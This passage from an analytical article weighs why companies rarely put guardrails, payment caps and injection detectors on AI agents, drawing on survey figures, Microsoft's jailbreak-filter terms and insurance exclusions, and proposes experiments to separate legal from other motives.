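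Restrictions on agents are uncommon, though, which that explanation alone wouldn't lead us to expect. In BCG's survey, 17% of companies were using guardrails for agents' actions, about the same as for injection detection. Another 34% were piloting such guardrails, so some of the missing controls may soon be in place. Many agents are also new, and a company testing its first one on made-up invoices doesn't need a payment cap yet. In the Check Point survey, 64% of organisations had agents in a pilot or in production, but TechInformed doesn't separate the two.

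| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of liability | Controls that answer a legal claim arrive before others that cost the same | Leaks are a leading worry, but AI-specific leak controls are rare |
| Policies are cheaper | Cheap technical limits are about as common as policies | Action guardrails are much rarer, but their costs are unknown |
| Detection works poorly | Companies skip detectors and restrict agents instead | Both are rare |
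| Agents are new | The gap closes as companies gain experience | Many pilots, but no survey followed the same companies over time |

The novelty of agents probably explains much of the gap, given how many companies are running pilots. Novelty is a weaker explanation for the 12% of organisations with agents in the Check Point survey that had already given those agents privileged access to core systems. The four explanations are compatible. A company may, for example, write a policy because its lawyer asks for one and put off the payment cap because its engineers are busy.

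### Data that would separate the motives

Microsoft may already hold some of the best evidence. The terms of its copyright promise to customers require a jailbreak filter for writing and code applications but not for several other uses. Microsoft could compare how many customers in each group turned the filter on before and after the requirement took effect in December 2023. If adoption rose only where the promise depended on the filter, the legal incentive was probably responsible. Comparing the same customers' limits on agents would show whether the extra work displaced other security work.

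Insurance offers a similar comparison because state regulators approved most, but not all, of the requested AI exclusions. Some companies will therefore lose cover for defamation while similar companies elsewhere keep it. Researchers could see whether those that lose it put more work into preventing offensive output and less into payment limits. They would need details of policy renewals. A lawyer quoted in Insurance News expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how widely insurers use the exclusions.

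An experiment could test motives more directly. Researchers could ask several hundred security managers to divide 100 hours of an engineer's time between preventing a leak and preventing an agent from robbing strangers, and tell them that each attack would do €1m of harm. Half would read that a regulator can fine the company for the leak, and half that it can fine the company for the robbery. If the first group gave leaks an average of 70 hours and the second gave them 40, the fine would account for the 30-hour difference.

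A third group could be told that neither attack carries a fine, and all three groups could be allowed to spend some of their hours building new products. If managers in the third group spent only 20 hours on security, that would support the investment view well, even if the fines also distorted how the other groups divided their time. People answering a questionnaire may be more public-spirited than people with a product to launch, so researchers would also want companies' own work records, with the date of each security task and the reason given for it, though a company's lawyers might prefer not to share these records.
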